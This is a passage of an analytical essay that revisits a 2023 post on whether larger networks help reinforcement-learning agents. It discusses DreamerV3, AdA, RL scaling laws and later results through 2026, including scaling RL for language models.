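AdA seemed to need a rich environment before size would help, but DreamerV3 improved with size even on Breakout, where the player moves a paddle from side to side. 1a3orn suggested this was because about 90% of DreamerV3's parameters are in its world model, and then asked whether that was true.

The share is about right, since the layer sizes in the largest 2023 version imply that the actor and critic together have roughly 20 million of the 200 million parameters. Enlarging DreamerV3 therefore mostly means enlarging a network that learns to predict observations. Every frame of play gives that network a whole image to reconstruct, even when there is no reward. AdA also learns a small predictive model, but one that predicts only rewards, values and actions. A simple task might give AdA too little to learn from for a large network to help,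 while DreamerV3 still has every frame to model.

The 2025 paper has some indirect evidence for this. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the world model's internal codes. DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstruction, whereas most earlier RL agents had relied on reward and value. *Scaling Laws for Pre-Training Agents and World Models* found its power laws in world models as well as in imitation learning. So most of DreamerV3's parameters are in a kind of model that can scale well.

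Neither result tests 1a3orn's explanation directly. In both DreamerV3 size comparisons, the actor and critic grew along with the world model, so the gains could have come from any of them. A direct test would enlarge one part at a time, or compare sizes with the reconstruction error switched off, in both simple and complex games. Reconstruction, at least, may not be essential. *TD-MPC2* describes a world-model agent that never reconstructs its observations but still improved with model and data size, up to a single 317-million-parameter agent that performs 80 tasks. But 80 tasks are hardly a simple environment, so this result doesn't settle whether 1a3orn's explanation is right.

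A simpler explanation is that the researchers scored DreamerV3 on the game it had trained on but tested AdA on tasks it had never seen. A large network that memorises the details of Breakout may play it very well, but a large AdA that memorises its training tasks in the empty room will do badly on new ones. This difference in testing may partly explain the tension between the papers, though given the mismatched teachers in the empty-room experiment, it is not clear that there is much tension to explain.

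### Robust engineering or lucky tweaks?

Under the post, one reader doubted that DreamerV3's methods would carry over to new problems as well as those of EfficientZero, the agent 1a3orn had written about earlier. The reader's main example was symlog, a function that DreamerV3 uses to compress rewards and some other quantities:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 becomes about 6.9, so the network can handle both without retuning. The reader thought that tricks like this build the programmer's knowledge of the environment's statistics into the agent. They did expect systems that learn their own rules for prediction to eventually scale better than ones tied to a fixed tree search, but didn't think RL had reached that point yet.

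1a3orn admitted to the same feeling about DreamerV3's "weirdly specific" optimisations, but thought elegance mattered less than whether the agent did well in many environments without retuning. Standard Transformer training also depends on a step that looks like a hack, gradually raising the learning rate at the start. Symlog might reflect something deeper, since human perception is also roughly logarithmic.

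1a3orn has the stronger argument about symlog. Using it requires only the very weak assumption that rewards may vary a lot in size. Some earlier agents clipped large rewards, which discards more information. MuZero, which EfficientZero extends, used a similar idea before DreamerV3, compressing its targets with a square-root function. Symlog did only slightly better than that function in the 2023 tests. DreamerV3's settings also transferred to other tasks. Hafner and colleagues tuned them on Atari and visual control, then got the best published results on Crafter and on BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks, without changing them.

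The 2025 tests, in which Hafner and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time, give some support to the reader's broader worry. Every technique helped on average, and KL balancing and free bits mattered most, but each technique was critical on some tasks and could make no difference on others. The techniques look like fixes for separate problems, and a new environment could bring a problem that none of them covers. At least one fix has proved useful elsewhere, though. TD-MPC2 adopted DreamerV3's method of rescaling returns, which divides them by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles.

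## What the post implied for timelines and what has happened since

*Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* makes a forecast without giving dates. Its case for investment depends on larger networks improving RL agents generally, doing so notably better than longer training does, and producing economically useful agents. 1a3orn still expected RL to grow slowly compared with language models, but now expected useful RL sooner than before.

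1a3orn never said what arrival date for useful RL had seemed likely before January 2023, so readers can't check the forecast against dates, though its conditions are easier to check. The post also mentions robotics as one possible use. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, could already teach a robot to walk in an hour, but industrial robots made little use of RL. 1a3orn asked whether larger models would need so little experience that new uses of robots would become profitable.

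### Early responses

As of June 2026, the post had three comments, including one by 1a3orn, and none discussed timelines. The reader who doubted DreamerV3's methods came closest. They expected scale to help but did not think RL could yet "take off to the moon".

About a week after the post, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published a fuller response, *Scaling laws for robotics & RL* (2023), in the newsletter Interconnects. He praised a post by "an anonymous account" for separating what was interesting from what was concerning in the DeepMind papers. The description fits 1a3orn's post. But Lambert was not convinced that DreamerV3's gains would change the field, because each agent learned a single environment. AdA came closer to what he wanted, but DeepMind had not shown that the trained agent could transfer to problems outside XLand. He concluded that environments, generalisation and exploration,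 rather than scaling, were "still the central problems in RL's future".

1a3orn and Lambert disagreed less than this suggests. 1a3orn's first condition was that scaling should work generally, and Lambert complained that nobody had shown that it did. The bigger difference was that Lambert thought researchers should demonstrate generalisation first and let scaling emerge from good work, while 1a3orn thought the scaling charts might already be a sign that RL was on the right track.

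1a3orn was more cautious than at least one earlier LessWrong writer. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (July 2021) introduced DeepMind's first XLand agents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who shared the announcement on LessWrong, called the work the "GPT-1" of goal-directed agents and expected that two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more compute would produce the equivalent of GPT-3. One reader objected that XLand's laws of physics never changed, so the agents were general only across terrain and goals. AdA's hidden production rules partly address that objection. Eighteen months after Kokotajlo's post, and with AdA's results available, 1a3orn would not say whether RL had reached even its GPT-2 stage.

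### What scaling laws showed in early 2023

The work on Connect Four and Pentago that preceded the post already had a rule for network size. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained small AlphaZero agents and had them play each other. When training time was not the bottleneck, the expected score of agent i against agent j in Connect Four was

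E = 1 ÷ [1 + (Nⱼ ÷ Nᵢ)^0.88]

where N is the number of parameters and a win counts as 1. An agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent would therefore score about 65%. The best network size grew roughly as the 0.62 power of the compute budget, so a budget ten times larger called for a network about four times larger.

If the same trend held for chess and Go, AlphaZero's network was up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train it. This is probably the claim about AlphaZero that 1a3orn cited. Neumann and Gros warn that the trend may not carry over, since chess and Go are much larger games and AlphaZero used a different kind of network. A smaller network also has a practical advantage, because AlphaZero searches through possible moves before choosing one, and a larger network leaves time for fewer search steps. When networks had equal compute for each move,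 increasing their size stopped helping sooner.

Hilton and colleagues extended scaling laws to games with a single player. To get around the uneven relationship between reward and skill, they measured an agent by its intrinsic performance, I. This is the smallest amount of compute that would train any model in the same family to the same average reward. They found that

I^(−β) = (N_c ÷ N)^α_N + (E_c ÷ E)^α_E

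where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Each term on the right is a bottleneck: the first shrinks with a larger model and the second with more experience. The best model size for a compute budget C follows from balancing the two:

N ∝ C^(1 ÷ (1 + α_N ÷ α_E))

The exponent on C was between 0.40 and 0.65 for three Procgen video games and about 0.76 for one-on-one Dota 2. It is about 0.5 for language models. Hilton and colleagues thought careful measurement might give 0.5 everywhere, but considered their results inconclusive.

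Except on a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, the best RL model for a given compute budget was smaller than the best language or image model, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. So the failure to find the right method, which 1a3orn had suspected, was not the only reason RL networks were small. Hilton and colleagues suggest that delayed rewards are part of the reason. When a reward arrives long after the action that led to it, it is hard to identify that action, and the agent needs more experience to average out the noise. To test this, they made the digit-labelling agent spread credit over increasing numbers of past actions, and the experience it needed rose roughly linearly.

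Their results also suggest a discouraging answer to 1a3orn's question about robots. They extrapolated the law to an infinitely wide network playing StarPilot, a Procgen shooting game, and found that it would match the final score of their largest real network with about half as much play. A person can score around 20 after a few episodes, but the infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to do so, about 10,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair because people can already recognise objects when they start playing, and the researchers expected pretraining to narrow the gap. But if the extrapolation is right, size alone would not make an agent trained from scratch learn nearly as quickly as a person.

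Hilton and colleagues also connected their work directly to AI timelines. The biological anchors forecasting method uses the human brain to estimate how large a transformative AI model would be, then uses a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to train it. The compute estimate depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. Training a model a million times larger would take 10^12 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.5, but only about 10^8 times as much with 0.76. RL measurements were too uncertain to distinguish between such exponents.

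### Larger networks since 2025

Later work has found several ways to make larger RL networks useful, though none works everywhere. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent on 10 or 50 tasks with a simulated robot arm. They widened a plain three-layer network until it had as many parameters as three more elaborate designs, and it matched or beat them all. Widening it further improved performance, with diminishing returns. Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, the part that estimates future reward.

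The number of tasks also mattered. With 10 tasks, larger networks had more dormant neurons, which barely contribute to the output and are a warning sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. With 50 tasks, there were almost none. This fits AdA's result that larger models benefit more from a larger task pool, and the finding comes from ten training runs per experiment instead of one. It is also a partial step towards the multi-environment learning that Lambert wanted, but all 50 tasks use the same arm and workspace, offer frequent rewards, and give the agent exact positions instead of camera images.

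A simpler change is to remove connections. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SimBa, a network design meant to scale well. On four difficult movement tasks, ordinary SimBa networks got worse beyond about 17 million parameters. When the researchers randomly removed connections before training, sparse versions of a 109-million-parameter network scored up to 40% higher than the full version. At the highest sparsity they tested, 90%, only about 11 million parameters remain, so the result shows the value of a wider and deeper network but not of more parameters.

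Adding layers hurt Ota and colleagues' SAC agent, but it can help under a different training method. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) trained agents with up to 1,024 layers to reach specified goals without rewards or demonstrations. The deeper networks improved performance between twofold and fiftyfold, depending on the task.

1a3orn suggested that DreamerV3 scaled because most of its parameters learn to predict. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this some support. When agents were trained only on reward, larger ones did no better on a simulated humanoid and could do worse on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Adding a prediction task seemed to help larger models use their capacity.

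1a3orn also asked whether Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man were typical of Atari. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models for Atari* (2026) suggests that no two games could be typical. When each world model was trained on one game, the effect of increasing model size differed between games. A single model trained on all 26 games improved steadily on every game as it grew, once it was large enough to fit its training data. These models learned from stored recordings, so they did not have to explore. Even with recordings, larger models don't always perform much better. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) reports large gains from 32 million to 308 million parameters but little more at 736 million. The largest model trained on smaller batches because of memory limits, which may explain the plateau.

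### Can small experiments predict large ones?

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether small RL runs could predict the results of large ones, as they can for language models. They trained agents with A2C, a simple RL algorithm from 2016, on the games Starpilot and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. They fitted rules to small runs and checked the predictions on runs 10 and 100 times larger.

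They measured skill with Elo ratings, as in chess, although both games have only one player. Two agents play the same levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a level. Predictions based on average reward were much worse, especially in Craftax.

In the fitted rule, scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute should add 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the new agent to beat the previous one on roughly four levels out of five.

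| Game | Training compute (FLOPs) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1151.5 | 1110.7 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2043.0 | 2087.5 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1392.5 | 1312.3 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2266.8 | 2185.9 |

These are good predictions by the standards of RL, but both of the largest runs fell about 80 points short. Among agents whose size the rule had chosen, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 123 points in Craftax, little more than half of the expected 224, and about 210 of the expected 241 in Starpilot. The researchers tried only one model size at 10^19 FLOPs, so a different size might have done better, but the Craftax trend could also be starting to flatten.

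The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%. It also played 135 billion frames to the earlier agent's 4 billion, because Zheng and colleagues wanted the best score from a given amount of compute rather than from a given number of frames.

Their rule for dividing compute is the kind 1a3orn said RL lacked. They measured model size by the compute spent on each frame, and found that the best size grew as the 0.44 power of the compute budget in Starpilot and the 0.43 power in Craftax. With ten times the budget, the best model is about 2.7 times larger and is trained on about 3.7 times as many frames. At 10^18 FLOPs, the size given by the rule was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but in both games an agent of that size performed almost as well as the best one.

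At 10^18 FLOPs, the best Starpilot model used about 14 times as much compute per frame as the best Craftax model, so the similar exponents do not imply a universal law. Hilton and colleagues had found the same kind of variation between environments. A developer therefore still has to run small experiments on each new environment before choosing a model size, though the results can be misleading.

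In Craftax, the larger of two models did better with 10^14 FLOPs, worse with 3 × 10^14, and better again with 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents were replacing one skill with another. The agents first earned reward by fighting enemies, then stopped fighting once they learned to enter the dungeon, which gives more reward. Swapping skills needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model did better during the switch because it could play more frames with the same compute. The agents' recorded achievements fit this explanation. A developer who had tested only budgets near 3 × 10^14 FLOPs might have concluded that larger models were worse. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law will cover every RL environment.

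The rule also has not been tested at the scale of the agents 1a3orn wrote about. AdA's main agent used about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 200 times as much as the largest run here, based on the computation per frame given earlier for an agent of its size. AdA also used a different algorithm and a Transformer memory.

### Large-scale RL came through language models

RL did become a major area of scaling, but through a method 1a3orn had treated as a side case. Developers now take a language model pretrained on text and train it further with RL, often on problems such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Exploration is easier for such a model than for AdA or DreamerV3 because it can already produce some good answers.

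Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied this kind of training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They found that performance follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. A standard curve of this kind is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B]

where R₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on RL, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the curve is. Far beyond the midpoint, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks approximately as C^(−B), the same power-law form as AdA's shortfall. The difference is that the ceiling is something to estimate, and one training method may have a higher ceiling than another.

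As Interconnects' *How to scale RL* explains, Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to results from the first quarter of the training compute and used them to predict results for the rest. This gives developers some of the predictability that 1a3orn thought would attract investment, but the method predicts the return on more RL training, not on a larger network.

The return on RL training compute may be poor. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of improving OpenAI's reasoning models, which are training them with more RL and giving them more inference compute so they can reason for longer. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much RL training compute. If the same relationship holds for smaller steps, matching the gain from 10 times as much inference compute takes 100 times as much RL training compute.

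Ord argues that RL produced impressive gains because developers started from very low spending, and that increases of this size will soon be impractical. Most further gains would then depend on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord takes this as a reason to expect slower progress. The estimate does not show that RL is a poor investment, though, because much of RL's value comes from teaching a model to use longer reasoning well. Without that training, a model might gain little from the extra inference compute.

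Neither result tests 1a3orn's claim about parameters. Both measure the effect of additional compute on large models already trained to predict text. They show that RL can be worth scaling after such pretraining, but provide little evidence about whether a bigger network would help an agent trained from scratch.

Language models' scores also rose during 2026 on unfamiliar interactive tasks, the kind AdA was meant to solve. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of new environments by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets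 Dumb* (November 2026). These scores do not show how much RL contributed, since pretraining, model size and longer reasoning could also have raised them.
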